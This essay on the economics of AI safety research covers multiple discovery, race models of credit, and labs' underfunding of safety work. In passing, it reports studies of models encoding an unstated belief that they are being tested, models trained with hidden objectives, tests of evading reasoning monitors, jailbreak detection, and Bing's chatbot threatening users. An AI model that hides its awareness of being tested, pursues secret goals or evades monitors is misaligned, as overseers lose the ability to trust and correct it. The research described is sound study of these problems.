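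Bricken and colleagues credit the other team's work as an independent response to the 2022 theory paper "Toy Models of Superposition", but the two efforts were in contact. Trenton Bricken had commented on Conjecture's report, and *[Replication] Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models* mentions that he had also reproduced its result on artificial data. "Toy Models of Superposition" had listed this family of methods as one of three ways to deal with superposition, which gave its readers an obvious next step.

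The second paper was not wasted. The teams studied different models, so each paper served as a transfer check on the other.

### Scaling up, and a test with random seeds

In 2024, OpenAI applied sparse autoencoders to GPT-4 and Anthropic applied them to Claude 3 Sonnet. Google DeepMind's interpretability team made scaling them up one of its two main goals and released a large public collection, Gemma Scope. Some of this work was duplicated, since each lab had to solve similar engineering problems. But Anthropic can't learn what is inside Claude from a list of GPT-4's features, so each lab also had a reason to do the work on its own model.

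Conjecture's report had suggested testing whether the features were real by checking whether two autoencoders found the same ones. There is only one correct set of features among many possible wrong ones, so two autoencoders that have both found it should agree. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, ran this check on autoencoders that differed only in their random seed, which sets the values they start training from.

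Paulo and Belrose paired the features of two autoencoders so that the pairs were as similar as possible. They counted a pair as shared if its similarity was at least 0.7, where 1 means the same direction, and if two separate matching methods both produced it. The autoencoders shared 42% of about 32,000 features in the small model Pythia 160M and 30% of 131,000 in the larger Llama 3 8B. When the researchers trained nine autoencoders on Pythia 160M, about 35% of the features in any one of them appeared in none of the others.

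Larger autoencoders agreed less. An older design was more stable, and earlier studies using it with fewer features had found over 90% agreement. Paulo and Belrose also learned that Google DeepMind had used a single random seed for the whole Gemma Scope collection. Another team's finding that features matched across layers probably depended on that choice, which shows how one popular resource can give many studies the same flaw.

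The features are less arbitrary than the 30% figure suggests. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that the stable features account for most of the performance in reconstructing activations and predicting text. The unstable ones matter little individually and seem to be different ways of dividing up the same underlying structure, so a model can have real structure without having one correct list of features.

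### The negative results

Newer autoencoders reconstructed activations more accurately, but this was weaker evidence of progress in the subfield than it seemed. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) found that the usual quality scores were broadly similar for trained models and for models with random weights, so a good score is weak evidence that an autoencoder has found what a trained model learned.

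In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried the method on a practical task, detecting users who want help with something harmful. Some requests used jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, and the final test included jailbreaks missing from the training examples. The team compared autoencoders with linear probes, which are simple classifiers that learn one weighted sum of the activations from labelled examples.

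The linear probes were almost perfect, even on unfamiliar jailbreaks. A detector using a single autoencoder feature could not fit its training examples. One using about 20 features could, but it did distinctly worse than the probes on the unfamiliar jailbreaks. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

Other groups got negative results when they tried to remove knowledge from models or steer their behaviour. Smith and colleagues gave basic research on autoencoders lower priority and speculated that the field had over-invested in them. They kept autoencoders as a tool, which they had used to find misleading formatting differences in their own data.

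*Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* reports that, in a similar project, sparse autoencoders repeatedly looked promising at first but lost their advantage once the researchers found a strong baseline. At least for detection tasks, this resembles the case of the lie detector that never worked much more than it resembles fishing out, in which the easy results have already been found.

The method's equation also treats a feature as having the same meaning at any strength, which may be false. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single steering vector (a direction added to a model's activations to change its behaviour) that steered the model on four different tasks when applied at four different strengths. Hewitt accepts that steering and linear probes often work well. But if directions do not correspond neatly to concepts, better autoencoders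 will not produce a complete list of a model's concepts.

Researchers did leave, or at least changed direction. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Google DeepMind's team described a wider move from reverse-engineering models to directly useful work. Lindsey (2026) announced a similar shift at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. Lindsey's reasons are mostly about demand. Newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, and real incidents of misbehaviour need investigating. A team can therefore have good reasons to leave a topic that still has plenty of easy results.

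Work on autoencoders has also continued. In the June *Circuits Updates*, Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) called them a valuable tool and presented a new version.

### The return to neurons

Researchers adopted autoencoders because neurons seemed impossible to interpret. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread the evidence. Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" (a neuron's positive or negative activations, taken separately) in the open model Qwen3-32B have one main function. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable.

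The two figures come from different models, tools and definitions, so the rise from 1.7% to 90% does not measure progress. The 90% figure is preliminary, and Cammarata says it depends on how one treats weak activations and what counts as one job.

Other groups reached similar conclusions. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, January 2026) found that a model's workings can be described as sparsely with neurons as with autoencoder features. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, November 2026), a companion to Cammarata's essay, reported that switching off the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations tested raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%. Thirteen days later, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellows programme, found that a neuron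 contributes two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases.

inneratom-ai (2026) soon challenged part of this in a reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, which tested 23 open models and allowed the same 2.9% rise in loss. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but more of them. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, while the number needed for each word or word fragment rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. A model can therefore have readable neurons and still be very hard to understand as a whole.

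Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that steering a model through its neurons works about as well as steering it with trained methods, but that neurons are usually worse than trained classifiers at detecting harmful text.

This history fits crowding better than depletion. Much of the field moved to autoencoders partly because of studies that used weak tools on small models. In the one-layer model from 2023, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability. Some researchers kept studying neurons, but few tools used neurons. Several groups got useful results from this neglected approach within a year, which would be surprising if interpretability had been running out of easy results. They had better tools by then, so it is unclear how much they could have found in 2023.

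### Training from human preferences

In 2017, "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences", by Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind, showed that software could learn a task from people's choices between pairs of short video clips. OpenAI used a similar method in 2022 to make language models follow instructions. In 2023, Rafailov and colleagues simplified the method with "Direct Preference Optimization", which trains the model directly on people's choices instead of first building a second model to predict them.

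The amount of data needed is a rough measure of effort per result. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) compares three examples. Meta's Llama 2-Chat used over 1.4 million human comparisons in 2023, and the open training recipe Tülu 3 used about 300,000 preference pairs in 2024. In the third, Chen and colleagues had an AI system, Claude Sonnet 5, design training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. Sonnet 5's best solution used about 2,400 examples and scored 65% on a behavioural safety audit, close to the released model's 72%.

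If easy results were running out, the amount of data should have risen, but it fell by a factor of almost 600. The projects are not directly comparable, though. The early version of Claude had already received some training on alignment-relevant data, and Claude Sonnet 5 tuned its solution on the same kind of audit that was used to score it. The two older projects also had to train for general helpfulness, and the figures leave out researchers' time. The figures weakly suggest that this subfield has become more productive, and they don't support the claim that it has become less productive.

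### New tools and cheap AI labour

New tools can reopen a subfield that seemed finished. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, May 2026) introduced a system that describes a model's activations in ordinary sentences. Anthropic used it to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases where the model's activations encoded a belief that it was being tested, but its output did not mention this.

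Another 2026 tool, the J-lens, shows which concepts a model represents partway through its calculations. By October, *Circuits Updates* (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, 2026) had announced a better version that also included an improvement from another project. The easy improvements to a new tool seem to come quickly, as Kortum's model predicts. The J-lens also makes older questions easier, and Shone and Dunlap used it to study what neurons contribute. Goodfire's neuron studies used AI agents to run experiments and write the descriptions.

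AI agents can also search for fixes to known problems. In March 2026, *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton) described an agent that reduced several safety failures. The larger study by Chen and colleagues five months later covered ten failures, including deception, jailbreaks and sycophancy (agreeing with users when they are wrong).

For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They began by surveying earlier research, and they shared their results on a forum. They could propose any training method that took about 30 minutes on one graphics processor, provided it did not copy answers from a stronger model. The target models were small, with 2 to 7 billion parameters. Each method's score was the geometric mean, across three to five benchmarks, of the share of the possible improvement it achieved, so a method that failed to improve any one benchmark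 scored zero.

The human baseline came from 28 researchers, each with at least a year's experience in AI safety and a paper on one of the failures. They had up to eight hours to develop an idea, and submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures. Chen and colleagues then implemented the ideas and tested them in the same way.

In Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after 6.4 hours on average. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score, while the humans closed 20%. On all ten failures, the agents' top method also improved on the untrained model in a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

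Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was uneven. The humans could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents tried about 150 methods per failure. Trying more methods raises the best score by chance alone. If every method were equally good and scores had a random error of 3 points, the best of 150 would beat the average by about 8 points, and the best of four by about 3. That could explain a narrow win, but not 85% against 20%. Being able to revise could explain much more of the difference.

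The checks for damage to the models' other abilities were also loose. Instruction-following scores fell for all ten failures, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. These drops passed because the check could reliably detect only drops larger than about 11 to 13 points. Some of the fixes may therefore have made the models noticeably less useful.

The price difference is still large. Chen and colleagues give a cost of $4 an hour for each agent, so a full run on one failure costs at most $960, excluding the cost of training the models. Eight hours of a researcher's time at $150 an hour costs $1,200 and produces about one idea.

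The agents also tended to choose similar methods. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, following a 2023 paper. On power-seeking, 95% used preference training. Yet other ideas were still available. When Chen and colleagues made agents discard any method that an AI judge found too familiar, the scores on these two failures were at least as good. In the behavioural audits, the more novel method did much better on power-seeking but worse on sycophancy.

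Starting agents from human ideas did not help, and neither did giving five agents different human-written directions. Separate directions had seemed to help in the earlier weak-to-strong study. Both groups of agents had read the same research survey, so these results do not show that human ideas are useless.

All ten failures had public benchmarks, which let the agents learn from hundreds of quick attempts. The agents might do much worse on problems where nobody can easily tell whether a solution works. Cheap AI labour could therefore reopen some fields while using up the easy results in others faster than people would. Alignment research would then look very productive until most of the remaining problems were ones nobody knows how to measure.

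### Credit for early results

Whoever first finds an easy result usually deserves less credit, because others would soon have found it. The 2023 autoencoder result looks easy in this sense. A theory paper had pointed to the approach, Conjecture had published a working example on artificial data, and two teams then succeeded at nearly the same time. If either team had worked on something else, the field would probably have lost little beyond that team's experiments. Conjecture's report had fewer visible rivals, but it was still replaceable because others were already working on the problem.

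Later evidence also changes estimates of a result's value. Assigning credit in 2024 by how many labs were using autoencoders would have given them too much credit as detectors. The researchers who showed that simple probes worked better deserve some of that credit, because they saved other people time. Negative results are worth the most in crowded subfields, where they can redirect more people. If 50 people are working on a method and a negative result moves half of them to better projects a year sooner, it frees 25 researcher-years.

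AI labour limits the value of early fixes. If a lab spent a year on a fix for sycophancy in 2024, and agents could match it in two days in 2026, the fix was worth two years of less sycophantic models plus whatever later researchers learned from it. That learning may be worth a lot. When Chen and colleagues removed the research survey from a run on sycophancy, the share of the gap that the agents closed fell from 29.4% to 20.7%. Each figure comes from a single run, so the difference could be due to chance, but it suggests that the agents succeeded partly because they could draw on earlier human research.

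## How soon a rival would have found the same result

The credit a winning lab deserves depends on how much later a rival would have found the same result, and on whether the rival's result would have come too late. The basic race model gives an estimate of both.

### Credit in the race model

Suppose again that four labs are trying to build a test for lying, each with an arrival rate of 0.25 per year, and one of them succeeds. Without the winner, the other three would have kept working at a combined rate of 0.75. The expected wait for the next finder is

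1 / ((*N* − 1)*h*) = 1 / 0.75 = 1.33 years,

so the winner brought the result forward by 16 months on average. The actual wait could be very different. Half the time it would be under 11 months, and about 6% of the time it would be under one month.

Before the race, a lab has a one in four chance of winning, so its expected contribution is a quarter of 16 months, or four months. Adding a fourth lab to the other three shortens the expected wait by the same amount, from 16 months to 12.

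A deadline changes the question from how long the wait would be to whether it would be too long. With the winner gone, the three rivals are racing against a deadline that arrives at rate *d*, and the chance that the deadline comes first is

*d* / ((*N* − 1)*h* + *d*).

This is the *counterfactual share*, the probability that no rival would have found the result in time. At *d* = 0.5, it is 0.5 / 1.25 = 0.4, so if the test is worth $100 million, the winner deserves credit for $40 million. If *d* is instead a discount rate of 0.05, the same formula gives the fraction of the value that would have been lost by waiting, about 6%. These two fractions are the reciprocals of 2.5 and 16, the factors by which the fourth lab's incentive to join was too strong.

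If everyone knows the exact deadline, the winner's credit depends on how much time is left. With two years to go, the chance that all three rivals would have failed is e^(−0.75 × 2), or 22%. With six months to go, it is 69%.

When labs differ in ability, the formula uses the sum of the rivals' rates. Suppose one lab has a rate of 1 per year and the other three have rates of 0.25. If the strong lab wins, the expected wait for the next finder is 16 months. If a weak lab wins, the expected wait is eight months, because the strong lab is still searching. A weak lab that wins therefore deserves less credit than the strong lab would for the same result.

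Funders should not add up these contributions, because the sum understates the labs' combined value. At *d* = 0.5, removing any one of the four labs before the race lowers the race's expected value by 0.067*V*, and four times that is 0.267*V*. But removing all four would lose the whole 0.667*V*, because none would be left to find the result instead.

### Estimating the wait from real gaps

Nobody can observe *h* directly, but when two teams find the same result, the time between their discoveries is a sample of the wait. If rivals work at a constant rate and never hear about the first team's result, the average gap over many similar problems estimates 1/((*N* − 1)*h*). A single gap gives a very imprecise estimate. If a second team finishes one month after the first, the true average wait could plausibly be anything from eight days to more than three years.

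The biggest difficulty is that rivals usually stop once they learn that someone has beaten them, so long gaps rarely appear in the data. Suppose the true average wait is 16 months, but rivals give up when the winner publishes six months after finishing. Only 31% of problems would then have a second finder, and the average gap among those would be 2.8 months. Treating that as the typical wait would greatly underestimate the winners' contribution.

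One correction is to include the time rivals spent searching without success. Suppose rivals also found three of ten results, after one, three and five months, and searched for each of the other seven for six months without finding it. The total search time is 9 + 42 = 51 months for three discoveries, or 17 months per discovery. This works only if researchers know how long the rivals searched, which they seldom do.

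Protein research shows how much estimates of a rival's timing can vary, even with good data. The 1,611 races that Hill and Stein studied came from 67,297 projects, so a second team finished about 2.5% of structures while the winner's data was still hidden. If those hidden periods averaged four months and every protein were equally contested, the average wait for a second team would be about 13 years. But if all the races were over a tenth of the proteins, the wait for those would be about 14 months, and the rest might have had no rivals. The number of races is consistent with both cases, which imply very different credit for the winners.

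When a team carries on after losing, its finishing date is also an unreliable measure of how soon it would have finished without a rival. In the same data, teams that lost before depositing their structure took 1.3 years longer to finish than teams that lost afterwards, partly because they expanded their projects. Using the winner's structure also helped some teams work out their own. Hill and Stein note that a second team cannot prove it would have succeeded without the first team's paper.

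Unpublished work causes the opposite error. A lab may solve a problem, see a rival's paper the next day and never mention its own result, or it may keep the result secret for commercial reasons. The lab that publishes then seems to have had no competition and gets too much credit.

Two teams may also finish close together because they relied on the same source. Suppose a problem stays open for five years, then somebody releases a new tool and two teams solve the problem within a week of each other. Neither team deserves much credit, because the other was about to finish. But the short gap does not mean that the problem was always easy, and most of the credit may belong to whoever built the tool. The two quantum-encryption proofs in July 2026, which relied on the same AI model, may be an example.

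### How common multiple discoveries are

In "Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery" (1961), the sociologist Robert Merton argued that independent discovery by several people is the normal pattern in science. He thought many discoveries with only one finder would have had several if rivals had not stopped when they saw the first publication. This makes his claim hard to refute, because any discovery with one finder can be explained as one that rivals abandoned.

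Merton suggested that great scientists still matter because each does the work of many others, who between them would eventually have made the same discoveries. In the race model, such a scientist has a high arrival rate and wins many races, so even if each win saves only a little time, the total contribution can be large.

Multiples can be common even if no discovery is inevitable. The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton argued in 1979 that chance might explain much of the pattern. Suppose researchers work on problems at random, and each problem gets one finder on average. The Poisson distribution describes how often independent events coincide, and it implies that 26% of problems would have two or more finders. These would make up 42% of solved problems, yet 37% of all problems would remain unsolved.

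Most famous examples of multiples come from historians, who remember the striking ones. Kim, Kojaku and Ahn (2025), in *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness*, searched for them systematically among more than 330,000 physics papers. They trained a model that places papers close together when later research uses them in similar ways, then picked out 18,417 candidate pairs of closest neighbours from the same year.

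The researchers could not check all the papers by hand, so they checked the 80 non-review papers with more than 300 citations. They classified 64 of these as simultaneous discoveries, but in 30 cases the same authors had spread one finding over several papers, so only 34 of the 80 had an independent counterpart.

If that proportion held for all the candidates, nearly 5% of the physics papers would have an independent twin. This is a rough guess, because highly cited papers may attract more rivals than ordinary ones. The method also misses every project that a team abandoned after losing. Because it matches papers by year, it does not measure how soon the second team would have finished.

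Kim and colleagues did find some very close races. Teams led by Burton Richter and Samuel Ting both announced the discovery of the J/ψ particle on 11 November 1974. If either team had not existed, the discovery would hardly have been delayed.

### Near-ties between AI labs in autumn 2026

Frontier labs have recently had several near-ties in mathematics. According to Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, OpenAI announced on 26 October 2026 that its model had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced this hypothesis in 1999. It is the conjecture that every method of solving a logic puzzle called 3-SAT needs at least 2^(*cn*) steps in the worst case, where *n* is the number of variables and *c* is some positive constant.

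Anthropic posted its own refutation the next day. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm on 16 October with no human input, and describes OpenAI's work as independent and concurrent. So Anthropic had the algorithm ten days before OpenAI's announcement, although OpenAI's model may have found its own version earlier still. The one-day gap between the papers mostly reflects when each company chose to publish, since a lab with a finished result has a strong reason to release it quickly once a rival has announced the same thing.

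*The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow on the blog Computational Complexity, mentions two simpler proofs that other researchers posted within days of the original. These proofs are not evidence that a rival would soon have found the result independently, because the researchers already knew that the hypothesis was false and had a proof to start from.

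If either company had not worked on the problem, the refutation would probably have appeared only days or weeks later. The delay would have made little practical difference. Szeider calculated that OpenAI's algorithm works by exhaustive search on any input small enough to fit in a computer's memory, so nobody was waiting to use it.

A second near-tie came on 23 November, when Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs that VP ≠ VNP. This conjecture from 1979 implies that no small arithmetic circuit can calculate the permanent, a quantity similar to the determinant of a matrix. *Transformation*, Quanta Magazine's weekly column on AI and mathematics, reports a gap of a few hours and describes AI companies as racing to solve famous problems. The techniques looked similar to Aaronson (2026, *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*), although the two proofs give different bounds. The models may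 have learned from much the same published mathematics.

Chance could also produce some same-day results, because the labs attempt so many problems. In *Open No More*, Fortnow (2026) reports that OpenAI released solutions to 372 open problems in one night in October. If two labs each solved the same 300 problems on random dates during one year, they would solve one or two of them within a day of each other. Fortnow adds that OpenAI's system solved under 10% of the problems it received. The published results therefore come from the problems that are easiest for current AI, which a rival's AI is also most likely to solve.

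The case closest to safety work is in cryptography. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) announced that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies are withholding their methods and the exact dates, so outsiders cannot measure how far apart the discoveries were. It is also unclear from the statement whether both companies found the same weaknesses.

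Here, the deadline is the day an attacker finds the weakness. Suppose each of two labs would find it at a rate of 1 per year, and attackers at a rate of 0.25 per year. If one lab finds it first, the chance that attackers would have found it before the other lab did is 0.25 / 1.25, or 20%. The first lab's warning is valuable, but 80% of the time the other lab would have given it before attackers found the weakness.

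A second discovery also suggests that attackers may be closer than anyone thought. Both companies are moving their own systems to newer cryptography by the first half of 2027, years ahead of their earlier plans. They cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. This argument is convenient for any lab that finds something dangerous, because it reduces the lab's share of the blame. The lab still bears some blame, since even a short delay would have given defenders more time.

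### Which safety results a rival would soon have found

All these near-ties are in mathematics, where problems can be stated exactly and software can check proofs. The labs can also choose from the same public lists of famous problems, and none of them needs access to a rival's model. Some safety problems are similar. When a failure such as sycophancy has public benchmarks, several labs can set AI agents to work on it and recognise a good solution. The first lab to find a fix may be only days or weeks ahead.

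AI also shortens the wait by raising the arrival rate. If *h* rises tenfold in the original example, from 0.25 to 2.5, the expected wait falls from 16 months to about seven weeks. At *d* = 0.5, the counterfactual share falls from 40% to 6%. If research keeps speeding up, past gaps between rival discoveries will therefore overstate future ones. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was open for 27 years before two labs refuted it in the same month.

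Other safety results are much harder for a rival to reproduce. Only Anthropic and those it gives access can examine the internals of an unreleased Claude model. If a safety problem has no agreed test of success, a rival may work on it for years without knowing whether it has the answer. Near-ties in mathematics are weak evidence about either case. The independent papers on sparse autoencoders in 2023 are more relevant, but they also concerned a method that anyone could try on a public model.

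We also can't infer from the near-ties how many labs will choose to work on a given safety problem. They show that *h* can be high when two labs work on the same question, but a lab that isn't working on a problem has an arrival rate of zero, however capable its models are. Suppose three rivals could each solve a neglected problem within two months of starting, but each has only a 5% chance per year of deciding to start. The expected wait is then almost seven years. At *d* = 0.5, the lab that does the work has a counterfactual share of about 79%.

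## Why labs underfund safety results they cannot profit from

A lab that could solve a neglected safety problem in two months may never start, because the solution would earn it too little. When a result prevents a disaster, almost all the benefit goes to people outside the lab, and a profit-seeking lab counts only its own share.

### One project, funded by nobody or by everybody

Suppose a research project costs $10 million and would cut the chance of a $1 billion disaster by five percentage points. Society's expected gain is 0.05 × $1 billion = $50 million, five times the cost. A lab that would bear 2% of the loss gains only $1 million, so it would not fund the project. Four such labs would gain $4 million between them, so they would not fund it even if they split the cost. A single lab would have to bear 20% of the loss to break even.

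Now suppose the same work also improves a lab's product by an amount worth 15 to that lab. Each of the four labs gains 16 for a cost of 10, so all four do the work. If they keep their results secret, together they spend 40 on something that one of them could have found for 10. The risk of disaster and the amount the work reduces it are the same as in the first case, so the product benefit alone raises the number of labs doing the work from zero to four.

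Courts could raise a lab's share by making it pay for the whole disaster, but a company cannot pay more than it has. If the lab owns 150, the project saves it at most 0.05 × 150 = 7.5 in expected damages, which is still less than 10.

In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Cristian Trout wrote that, as of December 2025, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft could easily survive a sudden liability of $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers will cover for one company, but many of the AI startups might go bankrupt. The startups' finances have changed quickly since then. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reports that Anthropic has $131 billion on hand.

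A lab that could pay out at most $130 billion would bear the full cost of a $100 billion disaster if a court held it entirely responsible. It would bear 10% of the cost of a $1.3 trillion disaster and 1% of a $13 trillion one. Its investors could also lose whatever else the company was worth, so the true percentages are higher, but they still shrink as the disaster grows. Insurance does not fix this. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Anthropic warned, in its filing to sell shares to the public, that the entire insurance industry may be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

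Trout nevertheless doubts that this cap on damages is the industry's main problem, and thinks the heads of OpenAI and xAI would act much the same if they had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash in case of an accident. Trout puts more weight on the race for market share and the difficulty of profiting from exploratory research.

### How a lab captures value from safety work

Labs profit most directly from safety work that makes their products more useful, as training from human feedback did for chatbots. Some safety work makes products less useful. Delaney and colleagues give the example of an AI system that manages a supply chain and so has to plan ahead and pursue its goals persistently. Research on stopping AI systems from seeking power could weaken those abilities, so a lab has less reason to pay for it.

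Companies protect their reputations by doing safety work when the public can see a failure and knows whose it was. Microsoft's reputation suffered when its Bing chatbot, calling itself Sydney, threatened users. If a failure comes from interactions between several companies' AI agents, it may not be obvious whom to blame, and no company gains much by preventing it.

Delaney and colleagues suggest that one reason for labs to study interpretability is that a good reputation among researchers helps with recruitment. The engineers whom labs want to hire read interpretability papers, though customers rarely do.

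Regulation can make safety work a condition of selling a product. The EU's AI Act requires safety evaluations of some general-purpose models, which gives labs a reason to develop evaluations. But labs also have a reason to make these evaluations easy to pass, so Delaney and colleagues want governments and philanthropists to fund evaluations regardless of how much labs spend. The law can also discourage safety research. A lab that builds a deceptive model to study deception creates evidence that it knew about the danger, which a court could later use to find the lab negligent.

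### What three labs published from 2022 to mid-2024

Delaney and colleagues did their study for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. They collected safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024, using the companies' websites and a keyword search of preprints whose first author worked at one of them. They found 80 papers, read their titles and abstracts, and put each in the category that fitted best.

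They then predicted how the labs' efforts would change, based on the commercial incentives for each topic.

| Topic | Share of the 80 papers | Prediction in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | 39% | No large fall |
| Interpretability | 24% | No large fall |
| Robustness to unusual or hostile inputs | 13% | No large fall |
| Safety evaluations | 11% | No large fall |
| Power-seeking | 4% | Some growth |
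| Honesty | 4% | Some growth |
| Safety by design | 3% | Little change in incentives |
| Unlearning dangerous knowledge | 3% | Some growth |
| Model organisms of misalignment | 1% | Little change in incentives |
| Risks from AI systems interacting | 0% | Little change in incentives |
| Controlling untrusted AI systems | 0% | Some growth |

Safety by design means replacing today's training methods with ones that allow stronger guarantees. Control means limiting the harm a model can do even if it is misaligned.

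The shares fit the capture problem fairly well. Human feedback, the topic with the clearest product benefit, had the largest share. Within that topic, Delaney and colleagues expected labs to favour ready-to-use methods over speculative ones such as debate, in which two AI systems argue and a person judges. Interpretability fits less well, because it accounted for almost a quarter of the papers even though its commercial benefits are indirect. Anthropic wrote most of those papers, perhaps more because of its history and values than because of the market.

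Paper counts are a crude measure of effort, because a paper might take two people a month or twenty people a year. Labs also leave some work unpublished, particularly on robustness, where a paper could help attackers. The search missed Google DeepMind's "Melting Pot", a set of tests for how AI agents cooperate, partly because its title contained none of the keywords. So the count of zero papers on interacting systems understates the labs' work in that area.

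The labs are also only part of the field. On the forum LessWrong, where Delaney and colleagues posted their findings, one reader guessed that outsiders had written more papers on unlearning alone than the three labs had on all topics combined. A topic's low share of the labs' papers therefore does not by itself show that it is short of researchers.

### How the predictions turned out

Several of the growth predictions look right. Among Google DeepMind's 2025 publications, *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* lists work on reducing sycophancy and on testing models for stealth and for the ability to evade monitors that read their reasoning. It also lists the company's general safety plan, "An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security". The plan includes monitoring meant to limit harm from a misaligned model, which is effectively control research.

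Delaney et al. also expected AI to assist with more safety research, but noted that full automation was a long way off. By 2026, Anthropic had teams of AI agents designing and testing fixes for deception, power-seeking and other failures, as Wen et al. and Chen et al. described.

The prediction about model organisms has held up worst. In "Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives" (2025), Anthropic researchers trained a model to pursue a secret goal and asked four teams to find it, and three succeeded. In "Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment" (2025), OpenAI researchers trained models on bad advice to study how misbehaviour spreads. Delaney and colleagues did allow that Anthropic might continue such work even against its commercial interests.

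There is less evidence about safety by design. A British government agency had committed £59 million to one version of it by 2024, so public money was covering some of the funding gap. These are all examples, not a new count, so they show that labs have begun working on a topic but not how much of their effort it gets.

Labs' incentives may have changed. Nolan quotes a statement in Anthropic's filing that its models write a growing share of its code and increasingly perform its research, including safety research. A misaligned model could sabotage that work or plant weaknesses in future models. Research on catching such a model would then protect the lab's own business as well as the public, so the lab would capture a larger share of the benefit. Delaney and colleagues saw little commercial use for control in 2024, when labs relied on their models much less.

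### Research that would cost a lab money

Some safety results have negative value for the lab that finds them. Suppose a study shows that a chatbot keeps lonely users online by flattering them. Fixing this is worth 20 to the users but costs the lab 5 in lost business, so the lab would not want the study done even if it were free.

In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) looked for signs of this problem in 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, written at five companies (the three above plus Meta and Microsoft) and six American universities. With help from an OpenAI model, they identified 1,178 of these as papers on safety and reliability and sorted them into eight types. They also searched titles and abstracts for terms related to high-stakes uses and harms, such as medicine, finance, persuasion and misinformation.

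Only 4% of the corporate papers covered any of these high-stakes areas. Company research increasingly focused on aligning and testing models before release, and only academics still paid attention to ethics and bias. Strauss and colleagues argue that companies have little reason to publicise findings that could put off customers, invite regulation or help people suing them. They mention lawsuits against Character.ai, whose chatbots allegedly encouraged self-harm among teenagers.

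But the figure for universities was only 6%, and universities have no chatbot to protect, so profit cannot be the whole explanation. Strauss and colleagues also point to limited access to data. Companies hold the records of how people use their products, and outsiders can rarely see them. Academics with good reason to study a deployed chatbot may therefore lack the data to do it, and the company that holds the data has a reason not to examine it.

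Academic habits may matter as well. *Whose Safety?* (2026) examined 2,182 safety papers from 2020 to 2025, almost all from machine-learning and language-processing venues. Of these, 72% were about interpretability, attacks on models or alignment training. About 1% studied people, 0.8% used evidence from deployed systems and 0.4% audited such a system. Running a benchmark is much quicker than following a thousand users for a year, regardless of who employs the researcher.

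These counts miss what companies learn privately from their own monitoring, which could be a great deal, but they fit other evidence about what companies choose to discuss. *Brainrot* (2026) searched American and Chinese developers' technical reports and model documentation from 2022 to 2025, and argues that addiction and the loss of human skills are overlooked risks. Hate speech and discrimination were a main concern from the beginning. Companies lose customers when a chatbot insults people, but not when people cannot stop using it.

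### Why exploratory research is hard to fund

Even research that helps every lab's business may go unfunded if no lab can keep enough of the benefit. Suppose a project costs 10 and would be worth 3 to each of four labs. Together they would gain 12, so the project is commercially worthwhile, but no single lab will pay 10 to gain 3. Unlike the disaster project, this one would go ahead if the labs split the cost.

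*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* argues that labs underfund exploratory safety research for much the same reasons that Arrow gave for basic research. A lab has to pay the full cost before it knows whether an idea works, and ideas and algorithms spread to competitors more easily than buildings or machines. The problem is smaller for minor refinements of training from human feedback, because they quickly improve the next product. It is worse for entirely new approaches, such as AI systems with mathematically proven safety guarantees.

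If experts are right that refinements will not be enough for more capable systems, the market is neglecting the research that matters most. Trout leaves open how much of each kind of research will be necessary, but argues that the field is young enough for basic discoveries. For example, the study of how to control untrustworthy AI systems began only in December 2023, with a paper by Greenblatt and colleagues.

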